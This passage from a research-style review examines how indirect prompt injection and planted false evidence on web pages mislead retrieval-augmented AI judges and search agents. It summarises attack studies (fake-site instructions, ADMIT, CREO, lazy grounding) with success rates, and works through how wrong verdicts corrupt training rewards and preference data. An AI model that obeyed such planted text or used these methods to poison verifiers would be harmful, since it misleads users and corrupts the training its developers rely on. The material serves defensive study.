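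The two collections differ in how often injected text is visible. Unit 42 classed 37.8% of the delivery methods it saw as visible plain text, while Khodayari and colleagues found that very few of theirs were visible. The groups found their pages in different ways and may have defined visibility differently, so neither result is a reliable estimate for the web as a whole. If Unit 42's figure is more accurate, removing hidden text would still leave a large share of injections in place.

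Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) is a better guide to change over time because its researchers scanned several versions of the same archive. They used Common Crawl rather than Google's search crawl. Common Crawl is a public archive that publishes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages and leaves out most social media. The researchers searched for phrases typical of injected instructions, had Gemini judge the intent of each match and whether it looked out of place on its page, and then had people review the results. Most matches in early trials were harmless, because many pages containing these phrases are articles about prompt injection.

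Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in the malicious category rose by 32%. Google published no counts, so this could be a rise from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Its post also doesn't mention adjusting for the size of each snapshot, so a difference in size could explain part of the rise. Google attributes much of what it found to website owners running experiments or pranks, and reports few of the more advanced techniques that researchers had published. Help Net Security covered this post and one by the security company Forcepoint under the headline *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which is more alarming than the measurement supports.

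The 32% growth figure is even less informative about judges, because Google's malicious category covers attempts to steal data and to destroy files. Google puts instructions that promote a business in AI answers in a separate category for search engine optimisation, and its post reports no trend for that category. That trend would matter most for factuality judges, because an instruction to favour one company's page is much closer to an attack on a verdict than an instruction to delete a hard drive is.

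### Fake sites and 26 models

The security company Zscaler included some newer live cases in its *CXO Monthly Roundup* (2026) for July. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns and, unlike the other field reports, tests the pages on a range of models.

In the first campaign, the attacker built a site that looked like documentation for a Python library and filled its code with search terms to help it rank. In hidden text, the attacker told AI agents that they needed a $3 licence key to resolve an error, and repeated this in structured metadata, which some agents may treat as more reliable than ordinary text. Zscaler gave an agent browsing and payment tools in a sandbox, with no spending limit and no real money. Of 26 models, four made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker's real cryptocurrency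 wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site's price, so they don't show that any AI agent was deceived.

The second campaign is more relevant to judges. Someone registered a domain that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and hid instructions on the site for models to treat it as the authoritative DeBank address and to avoid the word "auction", which appears in the fake domain. For this test, Zscaler removed the agent's payment tools and asked it which sites were trusted for DeBank. This is a judge's task, because the model has to read retrieved pages and decide which ones to believe.

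| Pages the agent received | Models that rated the fake site as legitimate |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the real DeBank site | None of 26 |
| The fake site and other web sources, without the real address | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

No model failed when it could compare the fake site with the real one. In the kettle case, this suggests that the attacker is more likely to succeed when the regulator's notice is missing from the top-k results. The audit of the Pravda network also supported this.

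The result needs some caution because Zscaler reports a single outcome for each model and does not say how many times it ran each test. GPT-5.4 apparently did worse with extra sources than with the fake site alone, which may just be chance. The fake page contained both hidden instructions and false statements about who owned it, so it is unclear from the test which of them misled the two models. The results also come from a sandbox, although Zscaler calls them evidence of real-world impact, and newer models have since replaced both models that failed.

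Zscaler linked the first campaign to ten GitHub repositories that pointed to similar sites. One site, which sells running shoes, also appears in Unit 42's list, so the two companies' cases are not fully independent. Another repository is named "llm-fact-check-protocol", a hint that the attacker had AI fact-checking in mind, but Zscaler lists only the repository and its domain and doesn't describe what the site contained.

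### Comparing assistants and judges

The table compares a typical browsing assistant with the retrieval-augmented judges described earlier. "Documented" means published designs or tests support the entry for both systems. "Inference" means the entry for judges is inferred from how they work, without a recorded case.

| | Browsing assistant | Retrieval-augmented judge | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the task | The user, who can ask for anything | The developer, usually with one fixed prompt for all answers | Documented |
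| Permissions | Can include email, forms, logged-in accounts and payments | Usually reading search results and returning a verdict; some graders can open pages | Documented for published designs; inference for private ones |
| Pages read | Often the one page the user has open, or a few search results | From a few snippets to chunks drawn from up to ten pages | Documented |
| Whether a person sees the result | Usually, because the user reads the reply | Rarely during training; sometimes in an evaluation, when people check a sample | Documented for some designs; inference for the rest |
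| Whether the attacker learns if it worked | Often, because money or data arrives | Rarely | Inference |
| How often the same page is reread | Whenever a user's request leads to it | With an evidence cache, up to once for every rollout on the prompt | Inference |

The most direct similarity is that both systems put text from untrusted pages into the prompt, so an instruction that survives text extraction for an assistant will often survive it for a judge. The kinds of attack demonstrated on Bing Chat also carry over, because discrediting a source or corrupting a query requires no special permissions. How often they would work on a current judge is unknown. The judge's narrower task may help it resist them, because it can treat anything except a statement about the claim as irrelevant, while an assistant has to accept many sorts of request.

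Pages written for assistants can also reach judges by accident. The fake DeBank site was full of phrases such as "DeBank Login", which is roughly what a judge would search for when checking an answer about logging in to DeBank. A judge that retrieved the page would read the same hidden claim of authority that the attacker meant for people's assistants. For now, this kind of accident seems more likely than an attack aimed at a training judge, because scammers already have reasons to write pages for shopping assistants and advertisement reviewers.

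Theft and unauthorised actions mostly don't carry over. A verifier that receives passages and returns a verdict such as "contradicted" can't read email or spend money, whatever the page tells it to do. A grader that browses is the exception. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a model can leak information just by opening a web address or running a search, because the request can contain the information. OpenAI's o3 grader had the prompt, the response and ten claims in its context while it browsed. A hostile page could in principle get such a grader to send some of this text to the attacker, including the grading instructions if they are in the same context. That could give the attacker some of the feedback that is normally missing. None of the field reports describes such a case.

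Some of the protections for assistants don't carry over either. According to ToolsLib's summary, Brave advises checking that an assistant's actions match the user's request and asking for confirmation before sensitive actions such as sending an email. Neither check would stop a planted page from changing a judge's verdict, because the developer asked for a verdict and recording one is an ordinary action that nobody would want to confirm thousands of times.

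A judge's errors are also harder to notice, because a wrong label looks the same as a right one. By contrast, a user who asks Comet for a summary may see the assistant open Gmail, and someone who asks an assistant for the news may wonder why a newspaper is missing.

An injected instruction that rarely works could still affect a score if the verifier reads the page several times. In Tong Chen and colleagues' design, the model writes eight rollouts per prompt, and the verifier may read the same cached page for each one. Suppose it followed the page's instruction in 3.9% of readings, the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found for plain text. If the readings were independent, the chance of at least one affected score would be 1 − 0.961⁸, or about 27%. They probably aren't independent, since the same verifier sees much the same text each time, so the instruction may affect most of the eight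 scores or none of them.

The field measurements all leave out pages that simply make false statements, and this gap matters more for judges than for assistants. Google began its scan by looking for phrases such as those that tell a model to ignore its instructions, and Unit 42 and Khodayari and colleagues also counted instructions. Germain's hot-dog article would probably have passed all three scans.

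## False evidence without instructions

Checking whether a verifier has disobeyed its operator won't detect a false-evidence attack. If the verifier believes the fake product-safety site about the Ostrell recall, it has misjudged the evidence, but it is still doing the job its operator gave it, which is to weigh evidence. Training a model to ignore commands in retrieved text doesn't help either, because the site contains no commands.

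The verifier can compare the article with the other passages, what it already knows, and whatever it can tell about the publisher. It can't always trust its memory over the page, because it would then reject the regulator's genuine notice along with the fake article. The experiments below mostly test how much protection other passages and prior knowledge provide.

### False passages beside genuine ones

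*ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether false passages can still mislead a fact-checker that also retrieves genuine ones. The fact-checker resembles the verifier in the kettle example, except that it assesses public claims instead of another model's answers. A retriever picks the 5 or 10 passages that best match the claim, and a language model reads them together and returns "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information" with a short explanation.

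The claims came from four datasets: FEVER (general knowledge), SciFact (science), Climate-FEVER and HealthVer. From each, the group took 50 claims that the fact-checker marked as supported before the attack and 50 that it marked as refuted. They then planted one to five passages per claim and ran the test with 11 models as the fact-checker. An attack succeeded only if it flipped the verdict from "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse. A switch to "not enough information" counted as a failure. The original verdicts didn't have to be correct, so the success rate measures how often attacks reversed the fact-checker's verdict, not how often the fact-checker was wrong.

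The attacker writes plausible text that contains no commands. Without access to the fact-checker's model or retriever, the attacker builds a rough copy of the fact-checker. A language model turns the claim into search queries and collects a few genuine web passages that contradict the verdict the attacker wants. A model then writes a false passage of up to 50 words, and a stand-in verifier judges the claim using that passage and the genuine ones. If the verifier doesn't return the verdict the attacker wants, the model gets the result and tries again, up to 50 times. The attacker puts the search queries at the front of the finished passage to help the real retriever find it.

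This attack does not need the real system's explanation of its verdict, a requirement that made Fact2Fiction hard to apply to judges. It convinced the stand-in on the first attempt for 41 of 100 FEVER claims and within five attempts for 65, at an average cost of 1.3 cents per success. Nearly all the models tested as writers never refused the task, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused in 6.5% to 23% of cases, depending on the dataset.

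One series of attempts aimed to persuade the stand-in that Amsterdam isn't the capital of the Netherlands. A flat denial failed because the genuine passages contradicted it, and several invented legal and historical stories failed too. The successful version acknowledged that Amsterdam is the constitutional capital but stressed that the country is governed from The Hague, which one of the genuine passages had already mentioned. In the kettle case, the more dangerous article might therefore be one that acknowledges the notice but disputes which kettles it covered.

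### How many verdicts flipped

The paper's headline result is an average success rate of 86%, with planted passages making up less than one millionth of the collection. That fraction applies only to FEVER and Climate-FEVER, which come with 5.4 million passages. HealthVer has 6,961 and SciFact 5,183, so five planted passages are roughly one in a thousand there. The fraction is also a poor guide to how much planted text the verifier read. The 86% comes from tests with five planted passages in which the verifier read the top five search results. On FEVER, 96% of the planted passages reached the top five, so the verifier usually had no genuine evidence to compare them with.

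The top ten with five planted passages is a better test of genuine evidence because it leaves room for five genuine passages. Wu and colleagues report attack success rates of 80% for open models, 67% for reasoning models and 65% for commercial models. The detailed results in their appendix average slightly higher, at 81%, 71% and 69%. Wu and colleagues write that reasoning models were the most vulnerable, but open models were more vulnerable by both sets of averages.

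The attack also worked with a single planted passage. Averaged over all 11 models and four datasets, it flipped 46% of verdicts when the planted passage was among the top five and 50% when it was among the top ten. Nine genuine passages gave no more protection than four, perhaps because the lower-ranked ones contained little about the claim. The rate varied considerably by model. With one planted passage in the top ten, it was 38% for GPT-4o, about 33% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 59% for Qwen2.5-32B.

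Prior knowledge helped the model resist false evidence, but not reliably. The researchers sorted FEVER claims by whether the model could answer them unaided. When the model's own answer, its answer from clean evidence and the correct answer all agreed, the attack succeeded 52% of the time. When the model's own answer and the clean evidence disagreed, it succeeded 75% of the time. When neither could settle the claim, the rate was 98%, although here the planted passage created a verdict where there had been none. Judges like the one Badshah and colleagues built search only when unsure, so most of their searches would fall into the two more vulnerable groups.

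These tests leave out an important protection, because the fact-checker saw only the text of the passages. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real systems also use the source, publisher and date. Some of the passages they print cite an invented authority, such as a joint statement by two health agencies. A judge might notice that neither agency hosts the statement, but only if it can see the web addresses.

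The flipped verdicts would also be hard to catch by reading the explanations, because according to Wu and colleagues, every successful attack came with an explanation that supported the false verdict. One of their examples is an exception. The claim was that Florida is the only state bordering both the Gulf of Mexico and the Atlantic, and a planted passage asserted that Alabama does too. The model o1-mini answered "refuted", but its explanation said that only Florida borders both and that nothing supported the claim about Alabama. It seems to have judged the wrong claim. An evaluation that stores only the label would still record a flipped verdict.

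### Compared with a plain instruction

Wu and colleagues ran four earlier attacks in the same setting with the same number of planted passages. One was an instruction injection, a passage with instructions to ignore everything else and return a particular verdict. The table gives the success rates for top-ten retrieval, averaged over the four datasets. Each cell lists the rate for one planted passage, then for five.

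| Attack | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to return a verdict | 40%, 25% | 14%, 8% | 18%, 14% |
| Misinfo-QA, fabricated text with no practice against a verifier | 34%, 51% | 19%, 46% | 27%, 41% |
| PoisonedRAG, false text that a model has tested without genuine evidence | 47%, 59% | 27%, 57% | 41%, 50% |
| CorruptRAG, a note that sources for the claim are out of date | 45%, 46% | 35%, 43% | 48%, 46% |
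| ADMIT | 53%, 78% | 38%, 68% | 48%, 63% |

Five passages of false evidence from ADMIT flipped 68% of GPT-4o's verdicts, while five instructions flipped 8%. Adding more copies made the false evidence more effective and the instruction less effective on all three models. Several passages that agree may look like corroboration, but repeated instructions probably look suspicious.

CorruptRAG falls between the two types. Wu and colleagues class it as an instruction attack, but its text contains no instructions for the verifier. The text falsely claims that the other sources are old and that the latest data contradict them. Against GPT-4o, CorruptRAG did much better than the plain command and, with one passage, almost as well as ADMIT.

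For these verifiers, a direct order to return a verdict was a much weaker attack than a believable false claim, and GPT-4o resisted such orders better than Llama 3.3 did. Yimeng Chen and colleagues also found that hidden false claims misled Gemini 3 Flash more often than hidden instructions did.

This comparison doesn't show that instructions in general are weaker than false evidence. The injection used a fixed, simple template, while ADMIT could rewrite each passage up to 50 times, practising on GPT-4o, which was also one of the verifiers. Vo and colleagues had much more success with instructions written for a relevance judge's task, even though they tested open models at least as recent as these. The ADMIT paper also doesn't report how many of its injected instructions the retriever returned, so some may never have reached the verifier. The only injected instruction it prints mentions an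 unrelated actor and orders the verdict that the fact-checker had already reached, so it couldn't have changed the outcome. This may be only a misprint, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the gap.

The models in every row are also no longer current, and newer ones may weigh conflicting evidence better. Every test used an offline collection into which the researchers inserted the passages themselves, as in the tests of Fact2Fiction. When the planted passages began with the search queries, the default retriever returned about 98% of them in a top five, but this is weak evidence of how they would rank on Google.

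An attacker may not be able to predict the exact claim a judge will check. To test this case on HealthVer, where many claims are about COVID-19, the group replaced the specific queries at the front of each passage with broad keywords. They planted five passages for each of 100 claims, and 26% of the claims were influenced by passages written for other claims.

### Filters and votes

Wu and colleagues tested several defences against ADMIT. FakeWatch, a classifier trained on real and fake news, labelled nearly all the planted passages as real. A filter based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, did worse than guessing because the planted passages often looked more natural than the genuine ones. Comparing the words passages share also failed to separate planted passages from genuine ones, because the attacker had access to genuine passages while writing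 the false ones.

Voting had mixed results. In these tests GPT-4o read ten passages. When five were planted and there was no defence, the attack succeeded 68% of the time on average. The rate rose to 89% when the model judged each passage separately and the majority decided. This makes sense if some genuine passages don't settle the claim. Suppose two passages report the K2 recall, three are shop pages that don't mention it, and five planted ones deny it. Judging them one at a time gives five votes for "contradicted", two for "supported" and three for neither. A model that reads all ten together can at least take into account that the two supporting passages are from the regulator and a newspaper.

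Two methods that first group similar passages did better. One gives each of three groups one vote, which lowered the average attack success rate to 49%, since five passages that tell the same story may count only once. The other adds a passage written from the model's own knowledge, groups it with the retrieved ones, and takes the group answer with the highest confidence. It lowered the average to 46%. The rate fell from 63% to 33% on FEVER but only from 82% to 62% on SciFact, probably because the model knows less about specialised science.

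Repeated searching didn't solve the problem. The group attacked ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and searching and write their own queries. Depending on the dataset, the attack succeeded 37% to 65% of the time with one planted passage per claim, and 88% to 94% of the time with five. According to Wu and colleagues, these agents tend to settle on a definite answer even when the evidence conflicts. SAGE also searches in rounds and must end with a verdict of true or false, so it may share this tendency, although nobody has tested it against ADMIT.

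### A single document on a health question

The most extreme case is a model that has one document and nothing to compare it with. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tests this on health questions, such as whether a treatment works. It uses 22 questions about COVID-19 from a 2020 research collection and 27 about general health from a 2021 collection. Both collections include documents that human assessors labelled as helpful or harmful. The study also uses documents that a language model wrote to mislead.

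The models answered users' questions rather than judging other models' answers. The group measured the percentage of responses that took the medically correct side. The table shows results for neutrally worded questions.

| Questions | Model | No document | Accurate document | Harmful document by a person | False document by an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General health | GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% |
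| General health | GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| General health | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| COVID-19 | GPT-4.1 | 86.3% | 95.3% | 70.3% | 19.2% |
| COVID-19 | GPT-5 | 86.3% | 94.8% | 80.2% | 31.1% |
| COVID-19 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.3% | 92.8% | 66.2% | 20.7% |

Accurate documents raised every score, but a single false document that a model had written from scratch reduced GPT-5's score on general health questions from 81.6% to 2.6%. This was the most effective of the six kinds of document tested. The model that wrote it had only the question and the wrong conclusion to argue for, so it wasn't tied to the wording of an existing text. On the same questions, AI rewrites of people's harmful documents did less damage than the originals. An attacker without source material may therefore do better than one who recycles existing misinformation.

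The models resisted false evidence better on COVID-19 than on general health questions. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained them more carefully on COVID-19 because it attracted so much misinformation. The pattern matches ADMIT, where false evidence worked best on claims that the model couldn't settle on its own. A claim about the recall of a fictional kettle would be closer to the general health questions, which include obscure remedies, than to the COVID-19 questions.

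The wording of the question also mattered. Given a harmful document written by a person, GPT-4.1 took the correct side on 50.9% of general health questions when the user's wording leaned towards the truth, and on 32.6% when it leaned the other way. A judge reads an answer stated as fact rather than a user's opinion, but a false answer and a planted page that agrees with it could reinforce each other in the same way. This study didn't test that.

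Amirshahi and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 a helpful document and a misleading one together. They report that the helpful document can preserve robustness and that the order of the two made little difference. In ADMIT, by contrast, genuine passages often failed to prevent a flip. The most likely reason is that the ADMIT attacker had revised each passage until it beat genuine evidence, while the health documents had not been revised this way. A good source may therefore protect against ordinary misinformation but fail against a deliberate attack.

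### True pages about a different question

A page can mislead a model even if everything on it is true. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted true answers to closely related questions. In their example, a user asks which film officially won the Best Picture award, and the agent finds an accurate page about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake. The agent then gives that film as its answer.

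To test this at scale, the group took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one into a similar-looking question with a different answer. They checked that the new answer was right for the new question and wrong for the original. Then they put documents containing the rewritten questions and answers into the search results and asked three search agents the original questions. For the benchmarks that use web search, they mixed these documents into stored or live Google results instead of publishing them, so the test doesn't show whether an attacker could get such a page to rank.

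Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average over the 12 combinations of agent and benchmark. The largest drop was for Tongyi DeepResearch on the XBench benchmark, from 69.3% to 52.0%. Tongyi DeepResearch gave the neighbouring question's answer in 27.0% of runs, compared with 23.0% for GPT-5 mini and 7.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. The main results don't include how often the agents gave that answer without the added documents, so some of these errors may have happened anyway. But Gemini 3 Flash improved from 43.0% to 52.3% on BrowseComp+, and in at least one case it used the nearby fact as a clue.

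Part of the difference between agents may come from which documents they opened. Tongyi and Gemini both received the added snippets on each of 100 XBench questions, but Tongyi opened at least one planted document on 74 of them and Gemini on 2. Many judges don't select which documents to open, because the software passes the text to the verifier automatically.

For the kettle, a planted page could truthfully report that Ostrell has never recalled the K2 Mini, a different product with a similar name. A careless verifier might take this as contradicting the claim about the K2. Checking the page's accuracy wouldn't prevent the mistake, because the page is accurate. SAFE made the same kind of mistake, without an attacker, over the nominations for *City of God*.

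Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep the exact terms of the question in view and to state what each piece of evidence supports before using it. This reduced how often it gave the neighbouring answer from 20.7% to 14.3% and left its normal accuracy about the same. Judges may make this error less often, since their whole task is to compare a specific claim with the evidence, but the kettle example suggests they would need to compare names and dates closely.

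### Adopting the false answer or giving none

So far, attacks have mostly counted as successful when the model reached the wrong conclusion. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also counted the cases in which the model stopped without reaching a conclusion. They tested search agents on questions that require several facts and inserted forged documents into the results of a controlled search system. The adversarial success rate is the share of questions on which the agent used a forged document as valid evidence. The adversarial paralysis rate is the share on which it noticed a contradiction it couldn't resolve and declined to answer. An AI judge assigned these categories after reading the agent's reasoning.

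The CREO attack keeps a set of written strategies for forging documents, tries them on the agents, and uses the successes and failures to write better ones. The agents' instructions can also include a description of these strategies as a warning. The table compares CREO with an earlier attack, AuthChain, in the first round on the HotpotQA benchmark, against agents whose defences hadn't been updated. Each cell gives the percentage of questions on which the agent adopted forged evidence, then the percentage on which it gave no answer.

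| Agent's model | AuthChain | CREO, no warning | CREO, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 58%, 0% | 48%, 23% | 30%, 30% |
| Qwen3-Max | 47%, 4% | 20%, 59% | 12%, 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55%, 8% | 24%, 65% | 7%, 82% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 34%, 4% | 8%, 29% | 1%, 38% |
| GLM-5.1 | 28%, 2% | 12%, 57% | 3%, 13% |

The rates vary widely between models. Without a warning, CREO got Qwen-Turbo to adopt forged evidence in nearly half of cases and Kimi-K2.5 in 8%. AuthChain was better at getting agents to believe its documents, while CREO more often left them unable to answer. This is partly because CREO counts either outcome as a success when it selects strategies. If leaving an agent unable to answer is easier than getting it to accept a lie, CREO will tend to select strategies that leave agents unable to answer.

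The warning raised GLM-5.1's score for correct answers with no sign of interference from 30% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted fewer forged documents after the warning, but it declined to answer more often and got no better at telling which document was false. Its score stayed at 11%.

These agents answered questions rather than checking claims, and their developers may have trained them to admit uncertainty in ways that a verifier with a fixed set of verdicts doesn't. The results here are from the first round only. Both the attack and the warnings changed in later rounds, so Wang and colleagues advise interpreting each result in light of the defence in place at the time.

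### Flipped and undecided verdicts

The definition of success affects how dangerous an attack appears. CREO's success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 without a warning is 24% if only adopting the false evidence counts, and 89% if refusals count too. ADMIT and Fact2Fiction use the narrower definition. In ADMIT's FEVER tests with GPT-4o and the top five retrieved passages, counting undecided verdicts would have raised the success rate by 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of planted passages. The health study records only whether a response took the correct side, so it doesn't make this distinction.

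ADMIT probably produced few undecided verdicts because its attacker kept revising each passage until the stand-in verifier flipped its verdict. Creating only doubt would be easier, because the planted article would just need to be credible enough that the verifier couldn't dismiss it, even if the regulator's notice was more convincing.

The two results also look different in a developer's records. A flipped verdict appears as an ordinary "supported" or "contradicted", usually with an explanation that agrees with it. Undecided verdicts can be counted, and a sudden increase on one subject might lead somebody to look at the pages. But searches that found nothing useful, which are common, get the same label. Conflicting evidence would be easier to find if the judge recorded it separately from a lack of evidence. Conflict alone wouldn't prove an attack, since honest sources disagree too.

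Some judges, such as SAGE and the verifier for the binary reward, cannot return an undecided verdict. When the passages conflict, these judges still have to give a definite verdict, and the wording of their prompts probably determines which one. Neither ADMIT nor the studies of search agents tested a verifier with only two possible verdicts.

The same problem affects how developers test a judge. If they measured only flipped verdicts, the warning given to DeepSeek-V3.2 would look like a success, because adoption fell from 24% to 7%. They would also need to count undecided verdicts and check how many claims the judge still gets right with the planted page in its evidence.

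## What a wrong verdict does to the reward

Training algorithms usually compare several answers to the same prompt, so the effect of a wrong verdict depends on the content of the other answers and how the developer turns verdicts into a reward. The examples below use published reward formulas with invented answers and verdicts.

### Eight answers to one prompt

Tong Chen and colleagues trained their models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores a group of rollouts for one prompt and gives each an advantage:

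A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. The algorithm makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In this design a group has eight rollouts, and each reward is 0 or 1.

Suppose the prompt asks whether the Ostrell K2 kettle is safe. Six answers correctly report the recall, and two say that Ostrell has never recalled a kettle. With correct verdicts, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or 0.433. Each true answer gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.58, and each false one gets (0 − 0.75)/0.433 = −1.73.

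If the verifier reads the planted article but not the regulator's notice, it finds that the article contradicts the six true answers but not the two false ones. The mean reward falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation stays the same. The signs swap, so the true answers get −0.58 and the false ones +1.73.

When k of the eight answers score 1, each of those gets an advantage of +√((8 − k)/k) and each of the others gets −√(k/(8 − k)). The rarer result gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude. The table shows the advantages for four groups.

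| The eight answers | What the verifier gets wrong | Advantages with correct verdicts | Advantages with wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 true, 2 false | Reverses every verdict | True +0.58, false −1.73 | True −0.58, false +1.73 |
| 8 true | Rejects all eight | All 0 | All 0 |
| 8 true | Rejects one | All 0 | Rejected answer −2.65, the rest +0.38 |
| 5 true, 1 false, 2 abstaining | Rejects every answer that takes a side | True and abstaining +0.38, false −2.65 | Abstaining +1.73, true and false −0.58 |

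When the verifier rejects all eight true answers, every reward is 0, so the reward doesn't push the model in any direction. The update may not be exactly zero, because GRPO objectives usually include a KL term that pulls the model towards its starting point (Xin, 2026, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*). Correct verdicts would also have produced eight equal rewards, so the planted page has changed nothing for this prompt. Rejecting everything does more harm in a mixed group, such as the one in the first row, where the model would not learn to avoid the two false answers.

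One wrong verdict can distort training more than eight identical ones. In the third row, correct verdicts would have given the model no training signal, but one wrong rejection gives a true answer the largest negative advantage possible in a group of eight. This could happen if only one rollout's wording led the keyword retriever to the planted article.

In the last row, the verifier accepts both the article and the notice as true, so an answer that reports the recall contradicts the article, and an answer that denies it contradicts the notice. The two answers that abstain contradict neither page, so they get a 1 under this reward. The algorithm therefore makes abstaining more likely and both the true and the false answer less likely.

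Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) prove a similar result for search agents in *EchoSpec*. Their reward gives an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, where λ is a penalty the developer chooses. In a group with no correct answers, dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, so abstentions get the same advantage whatever the size of the penalty. With two abstentions and six wrong answers, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, as in the table. When they trained with λ set to 0.1 and kept the division, the agent abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps, even though no one had attacked the reward. A planted page that makes true answers count as wrong would create more groups in which no answer is marked correct.

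### Rewards that count claims

A single wrong verdict changes the VeriScore-based reward of Xilun Chen and colleagues less than it changes the binary reward. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, all of them true. With correct verdicts, its precision term F/(T + 1) is 10/11, or 0.91. If a planted page leads the judge to mark one claim unsupported, the term falls to 9/11, or 0.82. Under the binary rule, one wrong contradiction verdict would lower the same answer's reward from 1 to 0.

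This group subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it uses four rollouts per prompt. If each of the four answers makes ten true claims and the planted page leads the judge to reject one claim in one answer, that answer's advantage is −0.07 and the others get +0.02. With binary rewards, the advantages are −0.75 and +0.25, eleven times as large. Learning rates and other settings also affect how much the model changes, so this ratio doesn't measure the difference between the resulting models.

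The smaller penalty can still teach the model to leave out a true claim. Compare an answer that makes ten true claims, including the recall, with one that leaves out the recall but makes the other nine. With correct verdicts, they score 10/11 and 9/10, so mentioning the recall raises the score by 0.009. If the planted page gets the recall claim rejected, the first answer scores only 9/11, so mentioning the recall lowers the score by 0.082, nine times as much as it raised the score with correct verdicts.

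The preference term, which is worth 0.1, might offset this, because an AI judge might well prefer a safety answer that mentions a recall. But that judge doesn't search, so it may also lack information about the recall. The model still has little reason to stop answering altogether, because an answer with no claims scores 0 on the precision term.

Luo and colleagues label reasoning steps using a threshold, so one wrong verdict can change a step's label. If the threshold were 0.7, a step with three supported claims would pass, but flipping one claim would lower its score to 0.67 and make it fail. Their model learns directly from the labelled text, without comparing a group of answers, so errors that affect every answer equally don't cancel out. If the planted page caused every step about the recall to fail, all of those training examples would teach the model to doubt the recall.

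### A preference pair that reverses

To train a baseline on preference pairs, Xilun Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt and calculated each answer's precision, the share of its claims that VeriScore marked as supported. They kept the pair with the largest difference in precision if that difference was more than 0.1 and the answers were of similar length.

Suppose each answer in a pair makes ten claims. Answer A has nine supported claims, three of which concern the recall. Answer B has seven, and one of its three unsupported claims is that Ostrell has never recalled a kettle. With correct verdicts, A's precision is 0.9 and B's is 0.7, so the dataset records A as the better answer. The planted article leads the judge to mark A's three recall claims unsupported and B's denial supported. These four wrong verdicts out of twenty lower A's score to 0.6 and raise B's to 0.8, so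 the dataset records B as better.

The 0.1 minimum gives some protection. If the article flipped only one of A's claims, the scores would be 0.8 and 0.7, and the rule would drop the pair because the difference isn't greater than 0.1. The same would happen if it flipped two of A's claims and B's denial. But the rule also uses the largest difference among the 45 possible pairs of ten answers. If the answers were equally accurate, the developer would normally drop the prompt, but a planted page that lowers only some of their scores can create a difference large enough to put the prompt in the dataset.

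The dataset doesn't record how large the difference between the two answers was, so training treats a reversed pair like any other. These errors can be hard to notice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on preference data with a random share of the labels deliberately swapped. With up to 30% swapped, the smaller model, DeBERTa, still picked the better answer more than 61% of the time, although the average gap between the two answers' scores shrank as more labels were swapped. Accuracy fell to chance only when half of the labels were wrong.

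A planted page concentrates the damage to the reward model on one subject, unlike random label swaps, which affect every subject. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack in which a training platform reverses the labels on a chosen topic, so the reward model learns the wrong preferences for it. An attacker could use a planted page to similar effect without access to the dataset, but would have much less control over which labels changed.

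That difference also limits what can be inferred from the very small poisoning rates in other research. *SAFER* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor, or flipping 0.3% of the labels to manipulate a model. The second result came from methods that chose which labels to flip, whereas the author of a web page can't choose which ones the judge flips.

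### One error, up to 32 scorings

An error in an evidence cache can affect many scorings. Tong Chen and colleagues trained for up to four epochs, or passes through the data, with eight rollouts per prompt per epoch. One prompt's cache can therefore supply evidence for up to 32 scorings. The retrieved chunks can differ between rollouts, but the answers often share the keywords that would bring up the planted article.

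Scoring a group of rollouts doesn't average out errors of this kind. Xin measured how strongly the errors of rule-based maths checkers were correlated within 24,998 groups of eight answers. The correlation was 0.53, so eight scores held about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Xin cautions that part of the correlation may come from some prompts being harder than others. These checkers don't read web pages, but a judge that uses the same page for every answer seems likely to make errors that are at least as strongly correlated.

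Repeating a prompt over several epochs also gives the model time to adapt to wrong verdicts. In the first epoch, six answers might report the recall and two might deny it. If the verifier keeps rewarding the denials, a later group might contain eight denials that all score 1. Because the scores are equal, the reward on this prompt no longer changes the model, and only the KL term or correct verdicts on other prompts about the recall could bring it back to reporting the recall.

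The live-search design of Xilun Chen and colleagues repeats errors less because it trains for one epoch and so scores each prompt only four times.

### How many labels one page can reach

A rough estimate of the number of wrong labels is:

wrong labels = labels scored × share touching the topic × chance of retrieval × chance of a flip given retrieval

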